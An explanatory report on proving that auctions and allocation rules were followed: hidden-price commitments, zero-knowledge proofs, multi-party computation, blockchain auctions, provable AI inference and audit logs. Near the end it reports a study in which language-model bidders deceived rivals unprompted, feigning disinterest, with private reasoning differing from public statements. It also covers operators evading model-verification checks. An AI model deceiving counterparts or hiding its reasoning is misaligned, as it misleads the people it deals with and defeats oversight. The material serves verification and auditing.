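Suppose a seller has chosen a price but does not want to reveal it unless there is a sale. If the buyer then offers $7, she can claim that the price was $7 all along. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) shows how she can fix the price beforehand and later prove that an offer was too low, without revealing by how much.

In a toy version, the price is a whole number of dollars from 0 to 7, and the seller has chosen 6, which is 110 in binary. She makes a separate cryptographic commitment to each digit. The public numbers are 2 and 3, and every calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23, as in the previous section's example. She commits to a 0 by raising 2 to a secret random power, and to a 1 by raising 3 to a secret random power.

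| Digit of the price | Secret power | Calculation | Sent to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3⁴ = 81 | 12 |
| 1 | 5 | 3⁵ = 243 | 13 |
| 0 | 3 | 2³ = 8 | 8 |

The buyer learns nothing from 12, 13 and 8, because each could have come from either public number. For instance, 3⁵ and 2⁷ both leave a remainder of 13. This works because the calculations produce only remainders of square numbers, and every one of those except 1 is a power of both 2 and 3.

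The seller could change a digit later only if she knew both powers. To find the second, she would have to solve a discrete logarithm problem, which here means working out which power of 2 gives 3. As in the previous section, this is easy with small numbers but too hard for an ordinary computer with the huge numbers used in real systems. The two public numbers have to be drawn at random so that she does not already know the answer.

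If the buyer offers $6 or more, the seller reveals the price and the three powers. He repeats the calculations and pays $6.

Suppose he offers only $4. The seller has to prove that the price is at least 5, or 101 in binary. A three-digit binary number is at least 101 if its first digit is 1 and at least one of the other two is 1. She therefore has to prove that she knows a power of 3 that gives 12, and one that gives either 13 or 8. For other offers, wherever the target number has a 1, the price must have a 1 in the same place or in an earlier place where the target has a 0.

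### Proving it without revealing the digits

The first proof uses an exchange devised by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr:

1. The seller picks a random number, say 7, and sends the remainder of 3⁷, which is 2.
2. The buyer replies with a random challenge, say 5.
3. The seller multiplies the challenge by her secret power, 4, and adds her 7 to get 27. Powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps, so she divides by 11 and sends the remainder, 5.
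4. The buyer checks that 3⁵ and 2 × 12⁵ leave the same remainder. Both leave 13.

The secret 7 masks the secret 4, so the answer does not reveal the power. The exchange is convincing because a seller who could answer two different challenges after the same first message could work out the secret power from her two answers. If she does not know the power, she can be ready for at most one of the 11 possible challenges. A real system has far too many possible challenges for her to guess the right one.

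The order of the messages is essential because anyone who chooses the challenge and answer first can work backwards to a first message that fits them. The second proof uses this. The seller runs two copies of the exchange, one for 13 and one for 8, and may split the buyer's challenge between them as she likes. She answers honestly for 13, whose power she knows, and works backwards for 8. Suppose the buyer's challenge is 7.

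| | Second digit | Third digit |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 13 | 8 |
| First message | 16, from 3⁶ | 9, worked out backwards |
| Share of the challenge | 3, whatever remains | 4, chosen in advance |
| Answer | 10, from 6 + 3 × 5 = 21 | 9, chosen in advance |
| Buyer's check | 3¹⁰ and 16 × 13³ both leave 8 | 3⁹ and 9 × 8⁴ both leave 18 |

The buyer also checks that the two shares add up to 7. He cannot tell which column is genuine, so as far as he knows the price could be $5, $6 or $7. If the price had been $4, or 100 in binary, the seller would have had to work backwards in both columns. That would have fixed both shares before she heard the challenge, so they would have added up correctly only one time in 11.

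In a common variant, the seller calculates the challenge herself by putting her first message through a public scrambling formula whose output she cannot control. The buyer does not have to be present, and the proof is a single message that anyone can check.

The same method works for a secret reserve in a second-price auction with public bids. In the sale with bids of $10 and $5, the operator could explain charging $9 by claiming that the secret reserve was $9. She can't do this if she has committed to a different reserve. If she committed to $4, she must prove that the reserve is no higher than $5, and the winner pays $5 without learning what it was. If she committed to $7, she opens the commitment and the winner pays $7.

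### Fixing any rule without disclosing it

A rule can be more complicated than a single price, and participants may want to know whether it rewards lying before they report their values. Suppose a seller offers half a chance of winning an object at one secret price, then the other half at a second. If the prices are $3 and $2, a buyer who values the object at $5.50 gets nothing by telling the truth, because half a chance is worth only $2.75 to him. If he claims a value of $6, he gets the object for $5. The rule is strategy-proof only if the first price is no higher than the second, and the seller can prove that this condition holds without revealing either price.

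She also has to prove that the buyer is paying the correct total if he gets the whole object. She commits to every digit she carries while adding the two prices, then proves each step of the addition. Because any computation breaks down into steps like these, she can prove the result of any rule the same way.

Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski turn this into a general theorem. An operator can fix any rule in advance, prove that it has stated properties, run it and prove that the result is correct, all without disclosing the rule. The rule has to be a program of limited length and running time, and the operator needs a written mathematical proof of the properties. The protocol meets four requirements:

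- **Implementing.** If the operator follows the instructions, the result is the one her rule gives, and every check passes.
- **Committing.** If every check passes, the result comes from a rule that has the stated properties and that the operator fixed before she saw the reports. A dishonest operator can get around this only with a tiny probability.
- **Hiding.** Participants cannot tell the operator's rule from any other that has the same proven properties and would have given the same result.
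- **Computationally unobtrusive.** Honest participants do little more computing than if the rule had been public, even when the protocol has to resist a very powerful attacker.

Only the committing and hiding guarantees assume that an attacker's computing power is limited. They hold if any one of four standard problems is as hard as cryptographers believe. These are the problem behind RSA encryption, two problems involving discrete logarithms, and a lattice problem called learning with errors. The protocol also needs a public source of random numbers that the operator does not control. Most people would not check the mathematics themselves, so they would have to trust software to do it, as they already trust a web browser to encrypt their messages.

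A tax authority could use such a protocol to show that its secret formula had selected a particular taxpayer for an audit, without revealing thresholds that others could then stay below. The taxpayer would know that the authority had not made up the rule afterwards, but she would learn only the properties of the rule that the authority had chosen to prove.

### Public rules and secret bids

Most auctions apply a public rule to secret bids. In *Practical secrecy-preserving, verifiably correct and trustworthy auctions*, Parkes, Rabin and colleagues (2006) use a form of encryption that lets anyone do arithmetic on numbers they cannot read. Given encrypted bids of $10 and $5, anyone can calculate the encrypted difference, but only the auctioneer can decrypt it. The auctioneer then proves that the difference is not negative, which shows that the first bid is at least as high as the second.

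With enough of these comparisons, the auctioneer can prove who won and what the second-highest bid was. To charge $9 in the opening example, she would have to prove that one of the sealed bids was $9, and none of them is. Nobody, including the auctioneer, can read a bid before the auction closes, and no bidder can change or disown one. She reads the bids afterwards to compute the result, so bidders have to trust her to keep their bids secret, but they don't have to trust her about who won.

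Some systems reveal part of the data instead of proving anything about it. *SoK* (2026) surveys one such system, BlockAuction, a design for private trading of financial assets. The operator publishes the decryption keys of the orders it matched, and the traders check the matches. Only the owner and the operator can read an unmatched order, so if the operator wrongly leaves an order unmatched, its owner may be the only trader who can object.

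Proofs also work when the operator tells each participant only their own result. In *Foundations of Platform-Assisted Auctions* (2025), the platform uses a digest, a short fingerprint of the full list of sealed bids. It proves to each participant that their private result is one of the results for that list. Because everyone checks against the same list, the platform can't show one bidder two rivals and another three, as the auctioneer did with the false third bidder in the previous section.

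### Dividing the computation

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result from the bids together without anyone reading them. Suppose two farmers want to buy the right to grow 10 and 5 tonnes of sugar beet at a certain price, and three servers must compute the total. Each farmer splits his number into three random-looking shares that add up to that number when only the last two digits of the sum are kept.

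| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First farmer's shares | 62 | 71 | 77 | 10 |
| Second farmer's shares | 20 | 48 | 37 | 5 |
| Sum | 82 | 19 | 14 | 15 |

Each server adds the shares it holds and announces only the sum. The three sums give the total of 15 without revealing either farmer's number. Servers can also compare secret numbers, but they have to exchange more messages.

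*Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* (Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, 2009) describes a system through which about 1,200 Danish farmers traded sugar-beet contracts in January 2008. The farmers all sold their beet to one company, Danisco, and did not want it to learn from their bids how well their farms were doing. Danisco, the growers' association and the researchers each ran one of the system's three servers.

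Any two of the servers could have combined their shares and read the bids, so the farmers had to trust that no two would collude. They also had to trust all three to run the program as written. The system hid the bids from any single server but gave the farmers no proof of the result that they could check. According to *Fully Private Auctions in a Constant Number of Rounds* (2003), most auction designs that divide the work among several auctioneers need a majority of them to be trustworthy.

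The bidders can also run the computation themselves. *MPC-EVM* (2025) describes an example with ten bidders where anyone caught cheating during the computation loses a deposit to the others and the seller. But people outside the computation have no evidence that it was correct. Renegade, a private exchange for digital tokens, therefore adds a zero-knowledge proof. *Cryptographic Security Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that two programs called relayers compute a match from secret shares and jointly prove that it agrees with the public commitments to the orders.

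*Cryptobazaar* (Novakovic, Kavousi and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches for auctions. For each possible price, the bidders jointly find out whether any bid reaches it, but not whose. Suppose three bidders pick the secret numbers 2, 3 and 5. Each bidder's multiplier is the sum of the earlier bidders' numbers minus the sum of the later bidders' numbers, which gives −8, −3 and 5. If none of their bids reaches the price, each bidder multiplies their number by their multiplier. The results are −16, −9 and 25, which add up to zero.

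To answer yes, a bidder replaces his secret number with a new random one. If the second bidder uses 7, his product is −21, and the total becomes −12. A nonzero total shows that somebody answered yes. The real protocol disguises these figures with the same kind of mathematics that hides the price, and each bidder proves that his answers come from a single valid bid. A bidder's secret is safe unless all the others collude. But if someone drops out halfway, the figures no longer cancel, so every bidder has to finish.

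### What recent systems prove, and how fast

*Censorship-Resistant Sealed-Bid Auctions on Blockchains* (Alpos, Heimbach and colleagues, 2026) describes an auction in which each bidder registers a secret number along with a deposit, then combines that number with the auction's identifier to create a pseudonym for that auction alone. A proof shows that the pseudonym belongs to the auction and comes from the bidder's registered secret, but not that the right bidder won. A MacBook made the proof in about 13 milliseconds and checked it in 0.9 milliseconds.

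A second proof shows that an active deposit backs a sealed bid, without revealing whose deposit it is. Making the proof took 47 milliseconds with 256 registered bidders and 159 milliseconds with about 4.3 billion, and checking it took about 1 millisecond. After the deadline, bidders open their bids to a committee, and the people who run the blockchain compare the opened bids directly to find the winner. The system also needs a network that hides who sent each message, which Alpos and colleagues expect to add between one and four seconds, a longer delay than the proofs cause.

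*Scalable Off-Chain Auctions* (Minaei, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which bidders open their bids only to the auctioneer, who publishes the winning bid with a proof that it is the highest. If everyone follows the protocol, the work done on the blockchain does not grow with the number of bidders. The system handled more than 1,024 bidders, whereas Riggs, the timed-commitment system from the previous section, reached Ethereum's limit with 20.

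Cryptobazaar finishes an auction with 128 bidders and 1,024 possible prices in under half a second, and each bidder sends and receives about 32 kilobytes. That is fast enough for Ethereum, which adds a block every 12 seconds, but too slow for an advertising exchange, where auctions have to finish in milliseconds.

The number of rounds can affect the total running time much more than the speed of the proofs does. *Novel Blockchain-based Protocols for Electronic Voting and Auctions* (2025) describes an auction in which the price drops by one step per block and each loser proves that he did not win. With a million possible prices and 13 seconds per block, the countdown would take almost 150 days by the paper's calculation. Searching for the highest bid by repeatedly halving the range reduces the million steps to about 20.

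The systems also differ in whom bidders have to trust.

| System | Who could read the losing bids | What a correct result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Parkes and colleagues | The auctioneer, after bidding closes | Sound proofs |
| Danish sugar-beet auction | Any two of the three servers together | All three servers running the program as written |
| Novakovic and colleagues | All the other bidders together | Sound proofs, and at least one honest participant in setting up the proof system |
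| Minaei and colleagues | The auctioneer, once bidders open their bids to her | Sound proofs and a working blockchain |
| Alpos and colleagues | The committee that receives the opened bids | An honest majority among those who timestamp bids, at least one honest committee member, and a working blockchain |

### Quantum computers

A large quantum computer could calculate discrete logarithms and factor large numbers. That would undermine the hidden price, the encryption that Parkes and colleagues use, and the proofs in Cryptobazaar and in the system by Alpos and colleagues. Of the four problems that can support the general theorem, only learning with errors would remain.

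A seller with a quantum computer could forge proofs or open a commitment to a different price, but only once she had the machine, so a sale settled years earlier would be unaffected. Secrecy is more urgent, because someone could copy encrypted bids now and read them when quantum computers arrive. Cryptobazaar and the auctions of Parkes and colleagues are exposed to this. The commitments to the hidden price would stay secret, because each is consistent with both a 0 and a 1, so no computer can tell which the seller meant.

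Lattice problems such as learning with errors are a leading basis for cryptography that resists quantum computers. Designers often add mathematical structure to these problems to make lattice systems faster and more compact, but attackers may be able to exploit that structure. The theorem does not depend on the structured versions because it uses learning with errors in its basic form.

### What a valid proof leaves open

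A proof establishes only the statement it was written for. If the auctioneer leaves the $10 bid off the list, she can still give a valid proof that the highest bid on the list is $5. The excluded bidder needs a way to show that his bid is missing. In the system by Minaei and colleagues, the auctioneer must confirm each bid she receives. A bidder whose bid is not on the published list can challenge her through a program on the blockchain, which determines who cheated and fines them. Putting an auction on a blockchain does not by itself prevent bids from being excluded. Alpos and colleagues point out that whoever assembles the next block can leave out rivals' bids, so that they never reach the auction program.

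Fake bids are harder to exclude. If the auctioneer plants a sealed bid of $9 and it is the second-highest, she can truthfully prove that the second-highest bid is $9. The previous section's commitments and deposits make planting bids less profitable but do not prevent it. The platform-assisted design also checks for multiple bids, but an operator who controls many identities can still enter one bid under each.

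A proof also does not show whether the inputs were right. In Boston, a valid proof that the district had applied its admissions rule would have confirmed the placements based on faulty grades. If each applicant's old school had signed her grades electronically, the district could have proved that it used the signed grades, but someone would still have had to check that the school had recorded them correctly.

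When the rule is secret, the operator can prove properties that do not address participants' concerns. For example, a school system could commit to a rule under which students choose in a fixed order, with an official's daughter first. It could then prove that the rule is strategy-proof and never assigns anyone an unacceptable school. Parents would have to demand proof of a more relevant property, such as that the order came from a public lottery.

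Some properties are too vague to prove. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski suggest that a company could prove to a regulator that its secret rule obeys a law, but only if someone can write the legal requirement as a precise mathematical statement. They exclude cases in which the regulator wants to know whether the rule respects the spirit of the law, because someone then has to look at the rule itself. Similarly, an operator that promises to choose the tender with "the best overall value" could prove that it applied a particular scoring formula, but not that the formula measured value.

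## Checking an AI model that carries out or forms part of the rule

An operator that scores tenders by a fixed formula can prove that it applied the formula. If an AI model supplies the scores or picks the winner, participants also need to know which model ran and what input it received. "Following the rule" then means something different in each of the three arrangements described in the opening section.

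When ordinary software applies a fixed formula, following the rule means that the announced program produced the result from the recorded reports. When a trained model supplies scores, the model is part of the rule. In the earlier advertising example, the platform followed its rule if it ran the declared model on the declared inputs and combined the estimates with the bids as announced. If the losing advertiser's 1 per cent chance of a click is a bad estimate, the fault is in the model, not in how the platform ran it. Declaring a model by name is not enough, because the owner can retrain it and keep the name. A cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, identifies the exact model without publishing it.

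When an AI agent applies a rule written in ordinary language, there may be no single correct output. The operator can define one by announcing that the winner is whatever a particular model returns for a particular prompt and random seed. Others can then check the run, but participants who wanted the tender with "the best overall value" are promised only that the operator will follow this procedure, not that it will select that tender.

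The operator also has to fix the prompt and the seed before it reads the tenders. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) points out that the same model can give incompatible rankings for the same task under two different prompts. Changing the seed can also change the ranking. If the model picks a tender from the operator's friend in one run out of five, an operator that secretly tries ten seeds has an 89 per cent chance of getting that result at least once, and can then publish it.

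### Proving every step of a model's calculation

Running a trained model on an input is called inference. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), a proof of inference lets a provider commit to a model and then show that each response came from that model rather than from a cheaper one that a routing service substituted.

Most of the calculation consists of multiplying numbers by weights and adding up the products. Suppose the inputs are 3 and 1 and the weights are 2 and 4, so the total is 6 + 4 = 10. A method called sumcheck lets a checker confirm this without repeating the sum:

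1. The prover draws a straight line through each pair of numbers. The inputs become 3 − 2x and the weights 2 + 2x, which give the first input and weight at x = 0 and the second at x = 1.
2. She multiplies the two lines and sends the checker the resulting curve, 6 + 2x − 4x².
3. The checker confirms that the curve's values at 0 and 1, which are 6 and 4, add up to 10.
4. He picks a random x, say 5, where the curve gives −84. The committed inputs and weights give −7 and 12 there, and their product is also −84.

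To claim a total of 11, the prover would have to send a different curve. Two different curves of this kind meet at no more than two points, so checking at a random x from a huge range would almost certainly expose her. Longer sums need one more round each time the number of products doubles, so a million products need about 20 rounds. For steps such as exponentials, the prover shows that each input-output pair she used is in a fixed table of correct pairs.

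Like the examples in the previous two sections, these proofs keep only remainders. Both 3 and 26 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 23, so a careless design would let an operator pass off a score of 3 as 26. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that divides by a prime of about 2.1 billion and limits the size of every number so that this cannot happen. According to Solberg's analysis, an attempt to prove a false statement succeeds with a probability of roughly 1 in 10³¹.

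The computing overhead of cryptographic proofs has fallen quickly. In March 2026, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues wrote in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that this overhead was usually a thousandfold or more and that full proofs of large models were infeasible. By November, proving a calculation with Sable took 41 to 50 times as long as performing it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the overhead of FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype, was 70 to 95 times.

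The table uses figures from Solberg and from Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, converted to tokens (words or parts of words) per second. Each system ran on a single graphics processor, but the processors and security settings differed, so small differences in speed mean little.

| System | Weights in the model | Tokens proved per second | Size of a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
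| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2.6 | Under 0.2 MB |
| Sable | 32 billion | 44 | 141 MB |
| Attestable | 31 billion | 53 | 5–8 MB |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, about 16 billion of them used for each token | 111 | 19 MB |

Ordinary processors are far slower. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large, a model with under a billion weights, took nearly nine minutes on 32 processor threads.

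A Sable proof of 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents, which is negligible for a public contract. But the platform in the advertising example expected to earn at most 3 cents from showing an ad. A model that only predicts clicks would usually be much smaller and cheaper to prove. Even so, the platform would probably have to prove a sample of its auctions afterwards instead of proving every auction as it happened.

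The two November systems also leave different gaps. Sable's proofs cover a whole reply, including the random choices between next tokens, which follow from a seed the operator does not choose. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token. It does not check random choices, and a reply that the operator has cut short still passes the check. In a tender evaluation, the operator could stop the text before the paragraph that favoured a rival.

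### The model that decides and the model in the proof

Models normally run on rounded decimal numbers, but these proofs need whole numbers, so the operator has to convert the model. The converted model behaves slightly differently. Solberg's version of one 32-billion-weight model chose a different most likely token from the original at 13.7 per cent of positions in a test text. FlashProve's version differed from its original at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another.

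This is not a problem if the operator announces the converted model as its rule and uses it for the real decisions. If the operator makes decisions with the ordinary version but generates proofs with the converted one, some honest results will have no valid proof, as Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*.

Song, an independent researcher, proposes to leave the ordinary model unchanged and prove that randomly chosen pieces of its calculation are correct, with an allowance for rounding. At the default settings, a provider could falsify just under half of the calculation, or just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Song accepts this because the method is meant to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model, and that substitution would corrupt nearly everything.

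An operator that wants a different winner doesn't need to save money, so it can run the whole model honestly and then change one token, the winner's name. A check of 105 random tokens in a 500-token reply would include that token only about one time in five. Song lists such small changes among the things the system does not protect against. For an allocation, the operator would at least have to prove the tokens that name the winner every time.

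Anchuri and colleagues go further and give up exact proof for speed. The server commits to the output of every unit in the network. The checker picks a random unit in the last layer, recomputes its output from the units that feed it, then does the same for one of those units, and so on back to the input. Checking isolated units would not work, because the outputs of a substituted model mostly went wrong in the later layers. The server's extra work takes milliseconds, and the test always separated models that behaved very differently. It provides much weaker evidence when somebody has slightly altered a model to favour one bidder.

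*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applied sampled proofs to a model with 70 billion weights, but only in a single run.

### Attestation by secure chips

A secure chip can run a program in an enclave, an area that the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The chip computes a short digest of the program and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A participant checks the signature and compares the digest with the one the operator announced. If the digest also covers the model's weights and prompt, the participant can tell which model the enclave loaded. The model can run in its ordinary form, and Xia and colleagues describe the method as fast.

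Participants have to trust the manufacturer's keys and the chip's design. *Cross-Chain Sealed-Bid Auctions Using Confidential Compute Blockchains* describes an auction in which bidders encrypt their bids so that only the enclave can read them. The enclave then finds the winner and signs the transfer. According to the paper, researchers have extracted secrets from such chips and forged attestations, and a breach of one enclave would break the auction and could let a thief take all the bidders' money. Song adds that the method ties the operator to particular chips, which rules out others such as Google's TPUs.

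A result can be wrong even when the attestation is genuine, because the program takes its inputs from outside. In the same auction design, the enclave gets the amount of each bidder's deposit from outside services, and if those services collude, it may calculate the winner from false figures. A digest is also little use to participants unless somebody has examined the program it was computed from.

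### Running the model again

A checker who has the model and its inputs can replay the run, but the results may not match exactly even if the operator was honest, because chips round as they add and the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 has no effect either. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Different chips or different numbers of simultaneous requests can change the order. If the resulting differences change one token in a language model's long evaluation, everything after that token can change too.

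The checker therefore compares the model's internal values and allows for small differences. *TOPLOC* describes a compact fingerprint of those values that the operator records during the run. In its tests, the comparison caught every unauthorised change to the model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. However, the checker needs the weights, the full prompt and usually the seed, which an inspector can obtain in confidence but a bidder seldom can.

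The tolerance gives the operator some freedom to choose the winner when scores are close. Suppose two ads score 3.000 and 3.001 cents, and the checker accepts differences of up to 0.01 cents. The checker would accept either ad as the winner, so the operator could favour an advertiser it prefers in every such near-tie. The surest remedy is to fix the order of every calculation, so that any machine gets exactly the same answer and the checker needs no tolerance.

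With exact answers, two servers can also check each other. If they disagree, a referee compares their intermediate results halfway through, then halfway through the part where they diverged, and so on. In a computation of a billion steps, the referee can find the first disputed step with about 30 comparisons, and recomputes only that step. Anchuri and colleagues give a protocol of this kind, which works if at least one server is honest. In a sealed-bid auction, the second server would also see the bids.

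### Testing for a swapped model

An outsider without access to the weights can still send test requests and look for signs of a different model. But Anthropic considers it unreliable to judge from output alone, and Song notes that occasional substitutions can't be detected from the text.

Suppose, for example, that an operator sends one request in 100 to a cheaper model, which gives a different result from the declared model one time in ten. A tester who knows the right answers will see an average of one wrong result per 1,000 requests, and needs about 3,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If the declared model also varies from run to run, and gives an unexpected result one time in 100, the tester has to distinguish an unexpected-result rate of 1.09 per cent from one of 1 per cent. Keeping both false alarms and missed swaps to 5 per cent then takes about 140,000 tests.

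The operator may also recognise the tests. Anchuri and colleagues mention "fairwashing", in which a provider uses a biased model for customers and an unbiased one during an audit. Even a reliable test would show only that the operator sometimes swaps models, and a bidder who lost a particular auction would not learn which model had scored her bid.

### Proving that a model has a promised property

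A proof that a declared model ran is useful mainly if somebody has already examined that model. *AViD Workshop 2026* makes this point about safety evaluations, which may no longer be valid once the developer modifies the model. Likewise, an inspector's test of a scoring model for favouritism may no longer be valid if the model is later modified.

The owner can also prove how well a secret model performs. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chose. Proving the operations covered by this method took about 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and a 512-token test. But a good score on the chosen inputs doesn't guarantee how the model will perform on others, and many promises about allocation rules concern every possible input.

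Strategy-proofness is one of those promises. Theorists have no general formula for the revenue-maximising auction of several different items, so researchers have trained neural networks to find good rules. RegretNet, which Paul Dütting and colleagues presented in 2019, takes all the bids and returns an allocation and payments. Its training rewards revenue and penalises regret, the most a bidder could gain by misreporting.

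Training usually leaves some regret. Suppose a learned rule charges the winner the second-highest bid plus 2 per cent of her own. With bids of $10 and $5, she pays $5.20. If she had bid just over $5, she would have paid about $5.10, so her regret is 10 cents. A tester who tried only a bid of $8 would have found a gain of 4 cents and underestimated her regret.

In 2020, Michael Curry and colleagues adapted the network so that a solver could search every possible misreport and certify the largest gain. The certificate applies to one set of true values at a time, so it does not rule out a larger gain at values nobody has checked.

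A safer approach is to design the auction so that bidders gain nothing by lying. The network computes each bidder's price from the other bids alone, and a bidder gets the object if she bid more than her price. Her own bid then cannot change that price, whatever weights the training produced. The checker only has to confirm that her bid never reaches the part of the network that sets her price. With several bidders, the designer also has to ensure that the same object is not sold twice.

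Under such a rule, as in a second-price auction, the winner still cannot see the bids that set her price. She needs proof both that the operator ran the committed network on the real bids and that the network does not use her own bid to set her price.

### How models behave when they are given a rule

An AI agent that runs an allocation has to be able to apply the rule correctly. In *Matching Markets Meet LLMs*, Hosseini, Khanna and Singh (2025) asked seven models to produce stable matchings between two groups. The best models did well with 10 people on each side. With 50 on each side and random rankings, only one model succeeded at all, in 8 per cent of cases, and spelling out the steps of deferred acceptance made no real difference. The models also often misjudged whether a given matching was stable, so they would have been poor at checking each other's work.

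These results are for models from early 2025. A current agent can write and run a short program for deferred acceptance. An operator that wants a reliable result should have the agent do this or use a tested program.

A capable model may still do something nobody told it to do. *Do Language Models Deceive?* describes art auctions in which language models acted as bidders. They behaved deceptively in 44 per cent of competitive interactions without being told to, for example by feigning a lack of interest. Their private reasoning also differed from what they said in public.

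A bidder can gain by misleading its rivals, so this figure does not indicate how often a model running an auction would break the rule. It still gives an owner reason not to rely on a model's own account of what it did. The owner should also repeat any checks after replacing the model.

A less dramatic problem is that the model has to fill any gap in the written rule, and a proof of inference would certify the result however it did so. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) examined which idea of fairness models appeal to when they judge an allocation. It warns that a model whose criterion is hidden or depends on the prompt's wording can shape results in ways its operator does not intend. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) cites earlier tests in which a model forced to make life-or-death choices favoured some nationalities and religions over others.

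### Letting the model translate and code decide

An operator can avoid much of this by using the model only to turn people's requests into structured reports and having fixed code compute the result. Several recent experiments divide the work in a similar way. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), for example, language models bid in auctions and a program computes the winners and payments.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, propose such an arrangement for Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced so that AI agents with different owners could work together. The protocol covers how messages travel but not whether an auction carried out through them follows its rule. In the proposed sealed-bid auction:

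1. Each bidder's agent sends the auctioneer a bid and a cryptographic commitment to it.
2. After bidding closes, the agent reveals the bid and the random number behind the commitment.
3. The auctioneer announces the winner and the payments.
4. A separate program checks each message before delivering it. It blocks any bid addressed to another bidder before the close, any revealed bid that does not match its commitment, and any payment that breaks the second-price rule.

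This would catch the operator in the opening example, who charged $9 when the bids were $10 and $5, but it would not catch a fake bid. Because the first message contains the bid, the auctioneer can read the $10 before bidding closes and enter a $9 bid under an invented name, and every later check will pass. If bidders sent only the commitment in the first message, as in Ferreira and Weinberg's auction, she could not read their bids in time to do this, and deposits would discourage her from entering fake bids without seeing the real ones.

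The experiments tested bidders, not a dishonest auctioneer. Three agents valued an object at 40, 65 and 90, and each of two small models played 30 auctions. The agent who valued the object at 90 always won. One model bid exactly 90 for that agent every time, while the other did so only once, with bids from 75 to 100. In an early run, the software that extracted bids from the models' replies took the first number it found, which was sometimes a step number in the model's reasoning. The auction code would have processed that number like a real bid.

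Discretion therefore remains mainly in translating customers' words into structured reports. Suppose a customer writes that she would pay $10 for a morning delivery, but that the afternoon is fine if it is much cheaper. The model must decide whether "much cheaper" means $7 or $3, and the code will give an exact answer either way. The operator can show her the structured report and have her correct and sign it before the run, while nobody knows which version would help her. Her signature is weak evidence that the report is accurate if she signs without reading it.

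An operator that supplies the agents can also favour people without changing the allocation code, by giving its friends a better agent. Practical Ecommerce describes an Anthropic experiment in which models traded on people's behalf. Sellers represented by the stronger Opus model earned an average of $3.64 more for the same item than those represented by the weaker Haiku. The median sale was about $12. The operator could also tell its own agents what others have bid, a deviation that Lovén and colleagues list separately from false prices and unfair allocation.

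Some rules require judgement however precisely they are written. Suppose a tender awards up to 60 points for price by formula and up to 40 for quality, which a model assesses. Tender A gets 52 and 30, and tender B gets 55 and 26, so A wins by 82 to 81. Raising B's quality score to 28 would reverse the result, and few people could say that 28 was wrong. The operator can limit its own room to influence the scores by fixing the model, prompt and seed in advance and publishing commitments to the quality scores before anyone opens the prices. It then cannot adjust a score to change the winner, although a bidder can still tailor a tender to get a higher score from the model.

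## Audit methods for outside inspectors

Here, an audit is an inspection by someone who sees more than any one participant. What an inspector can establish depends on whether she has the complete record of a run or only the bills of a few dozen advertisers.

| Method | What the inspector needs | What she can find | What can escape her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay from a log | All reports, the rule and any random numbers | A wrong result in any run she replays | False or missing reports |
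| Test participants | A way to submit reports of her own | Wrong treatment of those reports | Deviations aimed at other people |
| Statistical tests | One bidder's bids and bills from many auctions | Repeated overcharging | A single rigged sale |
| Pooled records | Many participants' cooperation | Results that do not fit together | Deviations that affect only outsiders |
| Code and change history | Access to the operator's systems | Hidden conditions and unannounced changes | Decisions made outside the program |

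### Logs and receipts

An inspector who checks an auction by rerunning it from the operator's records needs a log that the operator cannot change unnoticed. For example, if the bids in a second-price auction are $10, $5 and $3, the winner should pay $5. An operator that charged $9 could change the $5 bid to $9 in its records before the inspector arrives, and the rerun would confirm the price.

A hash chain is the simplest kind of tamper-evident log. For each new entry, the operator computes a digest from the entry and the previous digest. In a toy version, the operator multiplies the previous digest by 7, adds the bid and keeps the last two digits. Starting from zero, bids of $10, $5 and $3 give digests of 10, 75 and 28. If the operator later changes the $5 to $9, the last two digests become 79 and 56. Anyone who wrote down the 28 on the day of the sale will see that the log has changed.

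With this formula, the operator could get back to 28 by also changing the $3 to $75. Real systems use formulas for which nobody knows how to find such a match. The operator could also delete the last bid and present 75 as the final digest, so someone outside the operator's control must hold the latest digest. Kroll and colleagues suggest publishing such values in a newspaper or the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal.

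To check one bid in a chain, a bidder would need every later entry. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. With eight bids, it works as follows:

1. The operator computes a digest of each bid combined with a random number, which stops others from guessing the bid.
2. It combines the digests in pairs and computes a new digest for each pair: bids 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8.
3. It does the same with the pairs, which gives one digest for bids 1–4 and another for bids 5–8.
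4. It combines those two into a single digest, called the root, and publishes it.

The third bidder's receipt contains her random number and the digests of bid 4, the pair 1–2 and the group 5–8. She computes the digest of her own bid, combines it with the other three in turn, and compares the result with the published root. An operator that left out her $10 bid or recorded it as $4 cannot supply digests that lead from $10 to the published root. For a million bids, a receipt needs only about 20 digests.

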